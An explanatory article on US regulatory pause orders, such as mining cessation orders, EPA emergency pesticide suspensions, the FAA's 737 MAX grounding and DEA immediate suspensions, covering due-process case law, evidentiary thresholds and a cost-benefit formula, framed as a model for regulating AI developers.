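# Regulators' powers to stop an activity before a violation is proved, and their use as models for AI

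## What a pause order is and why the law allows it before a hearing

Some regulators can order a company or person to stop an activity if they have grounds to think it is dangerous, before anyone has proved that the activity broke the law or caused harm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a drug trial, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can tell a hospital or power company to stop using radioactive material. Regulators have comparable powers over mines, aircraft, food and pesticides. Proposals made in 2026 would extend the idea to the developers of the most capable AI models.

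A *pause order* is a regulator's order to stop or restrict an activity. The recipient must obey it before any hearing on whether there was a violation or a danger, and can contest it afterwards. The term covers orders with many names, including clinical hold, cessation order, summary suspension and immediately effective order.

A court injunction can have the same practical effect as a pause order, but a judge issues it only after someone has asked for it and given reasons. An injunction can also block a suspension. In 2021 the New York Racing Association barred the racehorse trainer Bob Baffert from three tracks. He sued on June 14, and after a hearing on July 12 a federal court forbade the association to enforce the suspension while the lawsuit went on (*NyRA vs Baffert ruling*, 2021).

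A pause order governs what happens next, unlike a fine, which takes money for something already done and leaves the activity running, or a recall, which reaches goods that have already left the factory. US law on surface coal mining provides for both pause orders and fines. As the U.S. Supreme Court described that law in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), an order to cease mining can take effect at once, while a civil penalty becomes final only after the operator has had the chance of a public hearing. Revocation ends a licence for good, usually after a hearing. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC may make even a revocation effective immediately if it gives reasons, and the revocation then works as a pause order until the hearing is over.

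### The three parts of a trigger

A regulator may issue a pause order only after making a finding, called the *trigger*. The trigger has three parts: how sure the regulator must be, how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come.

Ordinary life has examples of each. Someone whose gas alarm is sounding is surer of a leak than someone who catches a faint whiff of gas in the kitchen, and probably only the person with the alarm will leave the house at midnight. A loose shelf needs fixing sooner if it is over a cot than if it is over a laundry basket, though it is no likelier to fall. A worn tyre matters much more on a car about to join the motorway than on one that will stay in the garage until spring.

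The mining statute in *Hodel* included all three parts in its definition of "imminent danger." A condition qualified if one could reasonably expect it (how sure) to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the permit area (how bad) before anyone could fix it (how soon). Congress added a test that an inspector can apply on the spot, which is whether a rational person facing the same conditions would stay there for as long as the repair would take. Regulations under the statute similarly defined environmental harm as "significant" if it was appreciable and not immediately reparable.

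That definition sets no fixed number of days for how soon the harm must be expected. The test is whether the harm would come before the slower remedy could be completed, so a collapse expected in three weeks is imminent if the repair takes four.

Other triggers are less demanding. The banking statute at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988) let a regulator suspend a bank officer charged with a serious crime of dishonesty if his continued service "may" threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. The statute did not mention timing. The NRC's rule allows an order to take immediate effect where public health, safety or interest requires it, and also where the violation was wilful, which concerns the licensee's state of mind and relates only indirectly to harm.

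### How sure is sure enough

The "how sure" part is the *evidentiary threshold*. Statutes express it in stock phrases, most of them familiar from criminal and civil procedure. In the usual ascending order they are:

- Reasonable suspicion: specific facts that an official can state, as opposed to a hunch. US police need this much to stop someone briefly in the street.
- Reason to believe: a phrase common in regulatory statutes, with little settled content of its own.
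- Probable cause: facts that would lead a sensible person to think the matter likely enough to act on. This is the threshold for an arrest.
- Preponderance of the evidence: more likely than not, the ordinary standard for deciding a civil case.

The bottom and top of this list are fairly settled, but the middle is not. In police cases, some courts have equated "reason to believe" with probable cause, while others have placed it lower. It is also unclear whether probable cause means better than even odds. Judges have generally refused to put a number on it, and common paraphrases such as "a fair probability" could mean less than half. If probable cause can be less than even odds, a regulator who has it may lawfully halt an activity that is more likely safe than dangerous.

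Most pause powers require more than "reasonable suspicion", although people often describe them all that way. Under the NRC's rule, for example, the recipient can challenge an order by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and lacks "adequate evidence", which is the NRC's own threshold.

### Who must prove what, and to whom

A threshold sets how much evidence is enough, but not who must provide it. Lawyers distinguish the *burden of going forward*, which is the duty to produce some evidence first, from the *burden of persuasion*, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker in the end. Under the NRC's rule, a licensee who wants to escape an order's immediate effect has the first burden and must offer affidavits or other evidence. The NRC's staff has the second and must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and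 the need for it to take effect immediately. So a licensee who offers nothing loses, but if both sides have offered evidence and the officer still cannot decide, the staff should lose.

Some statutes place more of the burden on the recipient. The statute in *Mallen* gave the suspended banker a hearing at which he could show that his return was not likely to threaten depositors or public confidence. The Court presumed that the agency could leave the suspension in place if it was in doubt.

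If the dispute reaches a federal court, the judge usually applies a further standard from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which a court may set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge checks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a reason that connects them to its action, but does not decide afresh whether the activity was dangerous. A court may therefore uphold an order it would never have issued, or set aside a sensible one because the agency explained it badly.

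### Why the order may come before the hearing

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution bar the government from taking property without "due process of law". A licence or a job can count as property, and due process ordinarily requires some kind of hearing before the government takes it away. Over eighty years, the Supreme Court worked out when the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

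The first of the leading cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), concerned 47 barrels of poultry. By the company's account, city health officials called the poultry putrid in October 1906 and demanded it for destruction, as a city ordinance required. The company refused, insisting that the meat was wholesome. The officials then stopped the whole business, which held goods worth about two million dollars, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out. The company argued that a court should first decide whether the poultry was bad. The Supreme Court held that a city may destroy unfit food without notice or a hearing, even if the food could have been kept in storage for a while, because the owner can sue afterwards. The ruling is broad, since destroying food is permanent, while a regulator can lift a pause order.

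The law does not require a danger to health either. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the product was a vitamin preparation that nobody claimed was harmful. A federal official found, without a hearing, probable cause to believe that its labelling would materially mislead buyers, and the government made eleven seizures over four months, filing a court action with each. The Court found no violation. It held that one hearing at some stage is enough where only property is at stake, and that the company would get a full hearing in the court actions. It also held that the trial court had no power to review the official's finding of probable cause.

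*Ewing* offers only limited support for letting a regulator act alone. The official in that case decided only whether to start litigation, the Attorney General had the final say, and every seizure went before a judge. Many pause orders reach a court only if the recipient challenges them.

The general method came from a case about disability benefits. Eldridge had received payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency read his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him that it thought his disability had ended, let him reply in writing, and then ended his benefits. A full hearing was available later, but he wanted it first, and he had a strong precedent: two years before the cut-off, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials end welfare payments. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote that the process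 due in any given situation generally depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Applying these factors, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Mathews* that the government could stop Eldridge's benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing. Had Eldridge won his later hearing, he would have received every missed payment. A company that gets a mistaken pause order set aside does not usually recover the weeks of lost work, so the first factor can weigh more heavily for it than it did for him.

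Three years later the Court struck down a suspension in what is probably the most useful case of the series for drafting a pause power. John Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York. In June 1976 one of his horses tested positive for a drug after a race. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. But the state's rules presumed that a trainer whose horse tested positive had either drugged it or guarded it carelessly, unless he could rebut the presumption. Officials suspended him for 15 days. State law entitled him to a hearing but set no date for it, gave the racing board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout.

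In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court approved the first half of this scheme. The state could suspend a trainer on probable cause, and at that stage it could rely on its testing official's word even though nobody had cross-examined him. The Court rejected the second half because Barchi was "as likely as not" to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything, and the state had offered no reason for delay once the suspension had begun. Due process required a hearing that would start and finish "without appreciable delay". All nine justices agreed on this point, but four supported a separate opinion that would have left undecided whether the suspension could come before a hearing.

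*Hodel* applied these ideas to an order closer to the modern type. A coal-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, collapsed in 1972, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. Congress later required the Secretary of the Interior to halt a surface mine at once if an inspection found a violation along with either an immediate danger to the public or significant, imminent environmental harm. A trial court blocked this power because it thought the criteria were too subjective. It pointed out that three orders against one company were overturned on administrative appeal, but only after the company had suffered significant losses. The court also wanted the Secretary to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours instead of the five days the statute allowed.

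The Supreme Court reversed on every point. It said that protecting public health and safety justifies acting before a hearing, that the definition of imminent danger was specific enough to control inspectors, and that the three overturned orders showed the review process worked. It added in a footnote that "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" might present a different case, but three reversals were far from proving one. In *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee had stressed another reason to tolerate such orders, which is that the government only tells the operator to stop and does not take physical control of the mine. The distinction is fair, but it is little help to an operator whose equipment is useful only for mining.

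*Mallen* then dealt with how long the later hearing may take. The original 1966 banking statute provided no hearing at any stage. A court found that unconstitutional in 1976, and Congress rewrote the law to guarantee a hearing within 30 days of a request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. In December 1986, a grand jury indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the next month. He requested a hearing, which was scheduled for 19 days after his request, but he sued before it took place.

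A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court upheld the procedure, including the full 90 days. It weighed the private interest and the harm from delay to that interest, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the interim decision was wrong. The last factor counted most. A grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause to believe the banker had committed a felony. The Court later cited *Mallen* in *Gilbert v. Homar*, where it allowed a state to suspend a tenured public employee without pay or a prior hearing.

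### What must come afterwards

Courts readily allow a pause order before a hearing but are much stricter about what follows it. They rejected a 15-day suspension but upheld one with a possible 90-day wait for a decision. These results are consistent if the hearing must come in time to help the recipient. For Barchi, it probably would not have. The banker's suspension was open-ended, so a decision after three months could still return him to work, and an acquittal at his criminal trial would have ended the suspension even sooner. Short pause orders therefore need the fastest hearings, because a hearing a month after a two-week halt begins is of almost no use to the recipient.

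A regulator that relies only on its own staff's analysis lacks the outside check on the evidence that the grand jury provided in *Mallen*, so a court applying that case would probably allow it less time.

The mining statute dealt with delay by making a cessation order expire after 30 days unless a public hearing had taken place at or near the mine. Meanwhile, the operator could ask for temporary relief and go to court if the Secretary refused it. A delayed hearing therefore hurt the regulator, whereas in Barchi's case the suspension continued during the delay.

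The hearing need not resemble a trial. In *Mallen*, the Supreme Court held that due process does not always entitle a suspended person to present live witnesses, and that written material and oral argument may be enough. But recipients do need to know what they are accused of. Judge Meyer, writing for New York's highest court, agreed that a racing association could exclude a jockey if it had reasonable cause to believe him guilty of misconduct, and that a hearing need not always come first. But the association had violated due process because it excluded him without either a prior hearing or notice of what he had supposedly done.

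### Regulators that must ask a judge

The Constitution lets Congress authorise pause orders, but Congress did not give this power to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US workplace regulator. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove them. An inspector who finds such a danger must warn the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order. Only a federal judge can order the employer to stop, and an order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days.

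The drawback of this arrangement is delay. A trench without supports can collapse after the inspector visits but before a judge signs the order, and until then the inspector can only warn and persuade. The agency also has to make its case to a judge who may know nothing about trenches, at a time when its own knowledge is most limited.

In return, no employer has to shut down on one inspector's judgment, because a judge outside the agency examines the evidence before the order binds. The grand jury provided roughly the same assurance in *Mallen*. Whether it is worth the wait depends on how soon the danger could cause injury and how much harm a mistaken stoppage would do, and Congress evidently weighed these differently for coal mines. If the Secretary arbitrarily or capriciously fails to seek an order, the 1970 Act lets a worker who may be injured by that failure sue to compel the Secretary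 to seek one.

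## How much evidence should be enough

A regulator deciding whether to issue a pause order can err by stopping a safe activity or by letting a dangerous one continue. A higher evidentiary threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Better evidence reduces both, but an official who has to decide immediately can use only the evidence already available.

### Weighing the two errors

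Call the probability that the danger is real *p*. If it is real, a pause averts harm worth *H*. If it is not, the pause wastes *C*, which is the cost of a needless halt. On average, pausing is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

and the right-hand side is the threshold.

Suppose a halt would cost a company $50 million, and the accident it might prevent would cost $1 billion. The threshold is then 50/1,050, or about 5%. Imagine twenty companies in this position, one of which is about to have the accident. If the regulator stops all twenty, nineteen lose $50 million each for nothing, or $950 million in total, and the public avoids a $1 billion loss. The regulator would be right to stop them, though only just. But it would have a hard time defending its record to a legislative committee, because nineteen of its twenty orders would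 have been needless.

The calculation can also be done backwards, to find the ratio of *H* to *C* that a standard of proof implies. This may be its best use, since legislators often choose a standard of proof but seldom put a number on harm. A 40% threshold is right only if *H* is 1.5 times *C*, and "more likely than not" is right only if the two are equal. Anyone who wants a regulator to show that an explosion is more likely than not before it can stop a chemical plant is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that an explosion would be no worse than a shutdown.

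*H* is a net figure because stopping a plant that really is dangerous also costs output. If we use the full harm instead, the threshold becomes *C* divided by that harm. This barely changes the result in the example (5.0% instead of 4.8%), but a 40% threshold then implies a full harm of 2.5 times the cost of the pause.

### What the formula leaves out

*H* covers only the harm that this pause would avert. If the company has already stopped voluntarily, or the injury could not happen until long after an ordinary hearing, *H* may be close to zero even if the injury would be terrible. In a statute, the "how soon" part of a trigger excludes these cases.

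The formula also treats the decision as a single choice. A regulator can often learn more by waiting a week, or can order a short halt and investigate in the meantime. The formula gives the same answer for a 5% estimate based on decades of accident records and a 5% guess based on one alarming email, but the guess is much more likely to change within the week. When an estimate is likely to change soon, that favours a short halt if the harm could happen before then, and waiting if it could not.

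When the possible harm is very large, the threshold becomes too low to apply reliably. If *H* is $100 billion and *C* is still $50 million, the threshold falls to about 0.05%, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.05% from one ten times higher or lower. Almost any story about a catastrophe would then justify a pause order. A legislature can guard against this by requiring specific facts whatever the size of the harm, but regulators would then miss some dangers that produce no such evidence.

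Finally, the formula does not account for who bears the losses. The recipient usually bears *C* alone and rarely gets it back, while *H* may fall on strangers who had no say. Companies also react to thresholds. If one worrying incident report is enough to shut a plant, its managers have a reason to write fewer reports, and the regulator will have less evidence next time.

### Pesticides and the imminent-hazard test

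Federal pesticide law comes closest to making this comparison the test for when a regulator may act. Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. Before cancelling a registration, EPA must offer a formal hearing, which can take a year or more, but it may suspend the registration in the meantime if continued use would be an "imminent hazard". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979) that an imminent hazard exists if the risks of use during the cancellation proceedings appear likely to exceed the benefits.

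An ordinary suspension takes effect only after the manufacturer has had the chance of a quicker hearing. An emergency suspension takes effect immediately, so of the two, only the emergency suspension is a pause order in the sense used here. To issue one, EPA must again compare risks and benefits, but only over the months that the quicker hearing would take, as the Justice Department has explained in a court brief.

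The leading interpretation of "imminent hazard" came from a case in which EPA had refused to suspend two related pesticides, aldrin and dieldrin. The Environmental Defense Fund, a non-profit group, had asked for the suspension in December 1970. EPA's Administrator agreed that there was a "substantial question" about the pesticides' safety, which was enough to begin cancelling them, but he would not suspend them. Users put most of the product into the ground, where it was unlikely to travel far. Use was also declining, and he regarded the evidence of danger as mostly theoretical.

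The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the refusal in *Environmental Defense Fund Inc v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972). It held that opponents of a pesticide can immediately challenge a refusal to suspend it, because a mistake could do irreparable damage before the cancellation case ends. It accepted the Administrator's findings about harm, which respectable scientists disputed, because other respectable scientists agreed with him. The court said a suspension decision calls for "a preliminary assessment of evidence, and probabilities". It also repeated its earlier advice to consider both the size of the expected harm and its likelihood, which correspond to *H* and *p*. Later courts have drawn their usual test from the same opinion, which requires a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the "year or two" that cancellation realistically takes.

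The court sent the case back so that EPA could consider a new report from an advisory committee. As the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A* recounts, EPA again declined to suspend in December 1972, and cancellation hearings opened in August 1973. A year into the hearings, the Administrator moved to suspend after all, on evidence that had emerged since his refusal. The court upheld him in April 1975. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975) reports that his finding of a substantial likelihood of serious harm to human health was enough. Although the statute had changed in 1972, new evidence is the simplest explanation for his change of mind.

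An administrative law judge at the Environmental Protection Agency (an official who hears evidence and recommends a decision) advised against suspending the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane. The Administrator, Russell Train, suspended their major uses anyway. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Imminent Hazards from Pesticides* (1976) projected that use would fall by 70% for chlordane and 85% for heptachlor. The appeals court affirmed most of Train's order. Two officials could therefore apply the same test to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and a reviewing court would largely defer to the more senior one.

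The test is also easier to meet than "substantial likelihood" suggests. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the heptachlor ruling, *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976), notes that once EPA has made an initial showing of hazard, the manufacturer has the ultimate burden of proving that the pesticide is safe. The manufacturer therefore loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

#### The first emergency suspension

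EPA first used its emergency power on February 28, 1979, against most uses of two weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and Silvex. The case began with nine women near Alsea, Oregon, who said that forest spraying had caused their miscarriages. EPA sent the women's questionnaire answers to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, who all concluded that the data did not show a causal link.

EPA then commissioned researchers at Colorado State University to do a larger study, known as Alsea II. Using six years of records from seven hospitals, they divided the number of women hospitalised for miscarriages in each area by the number of live births there. The ratio was significantly higher in the sprayed area than in a rural comparison area or a nearby city. It peaked in June, and it rose and fell with the amount of spraying two or three months earlier. The researchers warned that a correlation does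 not necessarily mean causation. They also found a seasonal cycle in all three areas, including the city, where nobody had sprayed 2,4,5-T. And because they counted only miscarriages that led to a hospital stay, local differences in when women went to hospital could have affected the result.

EPA relied on more than Alsea II. Both weedkillers contained a contaminant, TCDD, that had harmed the young of monkeys and rats at extremely low doses. The spring spraying season was about to begin. EPA also judged that users would lose very little during the three and a half months of a suspension hearing, since they could buy other weedkillers. In the formula, *C* was small, so fairly weak evidence on *p* could be enough.

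Dow Chemical, which was the main manufacturer, sued six days later along with twenty other plaintiffs. The judge let them call witnesses, heard four days of testimony and, on April 12, refused to stay the order. He compared an emergency suspension to the temporary restraining order that a court may issue before it has fully heard an application for an injunction. Even if Dow had won that day, it would have missed about half of the peak spraying months of March, April and May.

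An order can fail in court if the regulator ignores *C*. *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an earlier suspension that a federal appeals court found arbitrary because EPA had not properly weighed the economic effects. The balancing need only be "rough and ready", a phrase EPA quotes from the case law, but the agency has to do it.

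#### DCPA in August 2024

EPA used its emergency power again in the 1980s, and then not until August 6, 2024, almost 40 years later (EPA, 2024). The 2024 order concerned DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal and used mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. The order (Federal Register, 2024) is a useful model for drafting others because EPA set out its findings under five headings taken from *Dow*: the seriousness, immediacy and probability of the harm, the benefits of continued use, and the nature and extent of the information available.

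The central evidence was a rat study in which a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed thyroid hormones in fetuses, while mothers showed no adverse thyroid effects even at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that some people handling the product could be exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams. It reasoned that similar disturbances before birth can lead to low birth weight, a lower IQ and impaired motor skills in humans, and that nobody would be likely to trace these problems to a pesticide years later. EPA modelled 39 ways of handling the product, and 37 still gave cause for concern with the best protective equipment or closed machinery. It identified no child whom DCPA had harmed and gave no percentage for the probability of harm.

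EPA was much more exact about costs. Growers of speciality crops such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue. For broccoli or cabbage grown directly from seed, other weedkillers and extra hand-weeding would cost about $40 an acre, or 1% of revenue, but growers who could not find the labour might lose over $700 an acre. It expected almost no effect on shoppers.

The manufacturer, AMVAC, had already told EPA in April 2024 that it had stopped selling the product, so an order could prevent less harm. EPA answered that growers still had stocks, that it could not check or enforce a voluntary promise, and that AMVAC could resume sales at any time. A regulator could reject almost any voluntary halt on the same grounds, though they were stronger here because the stocks were already on farms.

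"How soon" is the weakest part of the case. EPA asked for the rat study in 2013 and received the final version in August 2022. It published its exposure assessment in May 2023 and issued the order fifteen months later. Yet to skip a hearing, it had to find that the danger was too great to wait about four months. EPA delayed the order because it was negotiating label changes with AMVAC and gathering data on what growers would lose. But the evidence on the hazard was largely complete by May 2023, and by EPA's reasoning, pregnant women were probably working in treated fields throughout the delay.

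The gap of almost 40 years between emergency suspensions could mean that the threshold is too high. It could equally mean that most manufacturers give in once EPA threatens to act, as AMVAC did for all but two of its DCPA products, or that the economic case takes so long to assemble that few situations still look like emergencies when it is finished. The number of orders alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

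### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

Pesticide orders describe probability in words, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a rough numerical estimate when it was deciding whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. One of these airliners had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Engineers at the FAA's Seattle office wanted to ground the Boeing Max during the investigation because the accidents looked alike. One of them made a preliminary estimate that the chance of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA risk guidelines allowed. West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) quotes an FAA official as saying the analysis suggested "a 25% chance of an accident in 60 days" if nothing changed. The engineer never finished the analysis, and managers did not review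 it, because detailed flight data was lacking. Officials in Seattle and Washington decided to wait for more data.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 Max three days after the second crash. By then every other major aviation regulator had already done so, NBC San Diego noted. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reconstructed what the FAA had been waiting for. Preliminary flight data reached the agency on March 11, but its staff had trouble interpreting it in raw form, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. Wallace reported for CNN that competing data suggested different systems were involved in the two crashes.

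Even if the engineer's estimate was right, it does not by itself show that waiting was a mistake. Under the formula, a 25% chance of a crash justifies grounding if a crash would cost more than three times as much as a needless grounding. The two crashes killed an average of 173 people each. At an illustrative $10 million per life, that comes to about $1.7 billion, so a 60-day grounding would be worthwhile if it cost less than about $580 million. Grounding a whole fleet of new airliners for two months could well cost more than that.

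But the FAA could have considered grounding the fleet for just three days while engineers read the data. If the risk was constant, a 25% chance of a crash over 60 days is about 1.4% over three days. At 173 deaths a crash, waiting three days to act carried an expected loss of about 2.5 lives, assuming that the estimate covered only flights the FAA could stop. Weighing that loss against the cost of a three-day grounding makes the case for acting early much easier, provided the regulator can lift the order quickly if the data is reassuring.

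The FAA's best reason for waiting was doubt about whether the two crashes had a common cause. If they had separate causes, the engineers' main reason for expecting a third would have largely disappeared. Refining the estimate was not urgent, because even a tenth of it would have exceeded the guideline.

The other regulators acted within the same three days, so they probably had little more than two recent crashes of a new model and some apparent similarities between them. That was enough for them but not for the FAA, at least until the third day. The inspector general thought the delay was consistent with the agency's habit of waiting for detailed data, which suggests that the FAA was applying a higher threshold. But the FAA also oversaw Boeing, and it may have expected a grounding to cost more, or have been more willing to trust a design it had approved itself. The FAA allowed the aircraft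 to fly again only in late 2020, after Boeing had altered a flight-control system that had pushed the nose down before both crashes. This shows that the danger was real, but not that the evidence available on March 11 was sufficient. The inspector general recommended that the FAA record how it makes urgent safety decisions. That record would let a later reviewer tell whether officials had doubted the evidence or had asked for more than they needed.

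### Food detention after 2011

The FAA and the other regulators may have been applying different thresholds, but nobody had rewritten one, as Congress did for food. FDA can order a company to keep a batch of food where it is, which the law calls administrative detention. Under FDA's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004), which implemented a 2002 law against bioterrorism, an official needed "credible evidence or information" that the food threatened serious illness or death in people or animals. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 replaced this with "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded. FDA's *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2011) put the new wording into its regulations on an interim basis, effective July 3 of that year. The final version, FDA's *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of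 Food* (2013), left it unchanged. A detention lasts 20 days, or 30 in some cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Adopts Final Rule Authorizing Broad Authority to Detain Food* (2013).

Congress lowered the standard of evidence, as most accounts note, but it also removed the requirement of serious harm, which may well be the bigger change. "Misbranded" food can be safe to eat. Nutritional Outlook's *Editor's Page*, which followed the herbal products industry's objections, noted that FDA could now rely on the general statutory definitions of adulterated and misbranded food.

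Lowering both the evidence required and the seriousness of the harm required is hard to justify with the formula. Suppose a detention would cost the owner of a batch $100,000. If the food might cause $5 million worth of serious illness, the threshold is about 2%, and "reason to believe" looks reasonable or even strict. If the only problem is a misleading label that would do $50,000 of harm, the threshold is 67%, and FDA ought to be fairly sure before it acts. The "reason to believe" standard now applies to both batches. A detention costs less when the food keeps well, because the owner can still sell it afterwards, so a weak suspicion about labelling might justify holding tinned soup but not fresh fish.

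FDA declined to narrow the phrase. It said in the final rule that its decisions depend on the facts, and Food Dive reported that the agency would make them case by case. This gives inspectors flexibility, but the owner of a detained batch has little to judge the decision by.

FDA used the new power quickly. *FDA Updates Guidance on Administrative Detention of Food* (Carvajal, 2011) reports that by late October 2011, less than four months after the new standard took effect, FDA had announced its first seizure of food detained under it. Updated guidance also made clear that the power covered dietary supplements and food that never left its home state. The seizure shows that FDA was willing to act under the new standard, but not that it detained more food than it otherwise would have. Establishing that would require yearly detention totals from before and after July 2011. Even if detentions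 rose, the totals would not show whether FDA was acting on weaker evidence, acting against less serious problems, or doing more inspections under a new law.

### Drug suppliers and the 2016 definition

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors who handle controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. If a registrant's violation poses an imminent danger to public health or safety, the DEA can issue an *immediate suspension order*, which immediately removes the right to handle these drugs. If the danger is less urgent, it can issue an *order to show cause*, and the registrant can keep handling them until the DEA reaches a final decision.

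In April 2016, during the opioid epidemic, Congress defined "imminent danger" for the first of these orders in the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) concluded that the definition required a higher standard of proof. The Inspector General's counts, by fiscal year (October to September), do not support the suspicion that the Act caused the DEA to stop using its strongest power.

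| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Immediate suspension orders had fallen by 92%, from 59 to 5, before the Act passed. The steepest drop came in 2013, about three years before the Act, and the number rose in the year it passed. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported different DEA figures (65 in 2011, five in 2015 and nine in 2017), but they show the same pattern. The Act may have kept the number low afterwards, but the Inspector General had too little data to judge, and one year of figures after a change in the law is not enough to tell.

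Something else must have caused the fall. Part of the explanation is Florida, where the DEA ran two large operations in 2011 and 2012 against clinics that sold painkillers freely. A former official argued that the end of these operations made the later decline look worse than it was. Florida had 65 of the 142 immediate suspension orders issued from 2010 to 2012, but only one in the following five years. But orders in the rest of the country also fell by about two-thirds, from about 26 a year (77 in total) to about eight a year (42 in total).

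A court case may explain more of the slowdown in the DEA's use of suspension orders. On February 3, 2012, a federal judge temporarily blocked an order against Cardinal Health, a large drug distributor, because he could not see from the government's evidence how the company posed an imminent threat. The government produced more evidence at a second hearing on February 29, and he let the DEA enforce the order. According to a lawyer who defended the case and later joined the DEA, the judge said he would never have blocked the order if he had seen everything at the start, and that colleagues of his thought the DEA was "cutting corners". A DEA manager involved in the case told the Inspector General that the agency's use of these orders began to slow afterwards.

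The statute had not changed. The DEA had enough evidence against Cardinal Health, and it won. But its lawyers learned to expect close questioning from judges, and the section chief told the Inspector General that he wanted every case to stand up in court. That is a sensible aim for a lawyer, but it means that investigators have to satisfy the agency's legal office first, and then the statute.

In a California case, investigators asked in March 2015 for the immediate suspension of a 62-year-old doctor's registration. They had pictures and text messages showing that he gave opioids to three addicted patients in their twenties in exchange for sex. The DEA's lawyers found the allegations deeply troubling but did not authorise an order, because the file contained neither the prescriptions nor the patients' records. The investigators took the case to federal prosecutors instead, and the doctor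 later pleaded guilty and went to prison. The DEA did not issue even an order to show cause until September 2016, and he gave up his registration that November, twenty months after the request. The investigators seem to have had strong evidence that he was dangerous, but they lacked the kind of evidence the lawyers needed to prove improper prescribing at a hearing.

By then the DEA's lawyers and investigators were barely cooperating. A former acting head of the agency described their relations as historically "toxic", and staff on both sides said field offices had become reluctant to send in cases, particularly requests for immediate suspension. The DEA also gave other explanations: doctors were writing fewer prescriptions, staff lacked training in these procedures, some requests would have interfered with criminal investigations, and in some years more registrants voluntarily gave up their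 registrations. It had also begun to pursue distributors and pharmacies, whose cases take more work.

Orders to show cause also fell until 2014, which fits a general shortage of cases or staff. But they then recovered and in 2017 reached their highest level in ten years, while immediate suspensions stayed rare. A shortage of cases cannot easily explain that difference. More likely, the DEA still wanted to act against registrants but had become unwilling to do so before a hearing, perhaps because of the courts, its own lawyers, or both.

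One former acting head thought the 2016 Act would matter mainly because of timing. He said that if the alleged harm was already a year old when investigators brought the case to the lawyers, they could no longer show an imminent threat and would have to use the slower route. If he was right, the Act made delay in preparing a case a bigger obstacle to fast action than weak evidence.

The DEA was also slow after it had issued an order. An earlier review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that final decisions on immediate suspensions took an average of 647 days in 2008 and 459 days in 2012, against a goal of 180. A wrongly suspended pharmacy may go out of business if it cannot dispense controlled drugs for fifteen months. In the formula, such a delay raises *C* and therefore the threshold. If the DEA had been able to decide within a month, it could have justified suspending registrants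 on weaker evidence than it needed in 2012.

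## How the FDA holds a clinical trial

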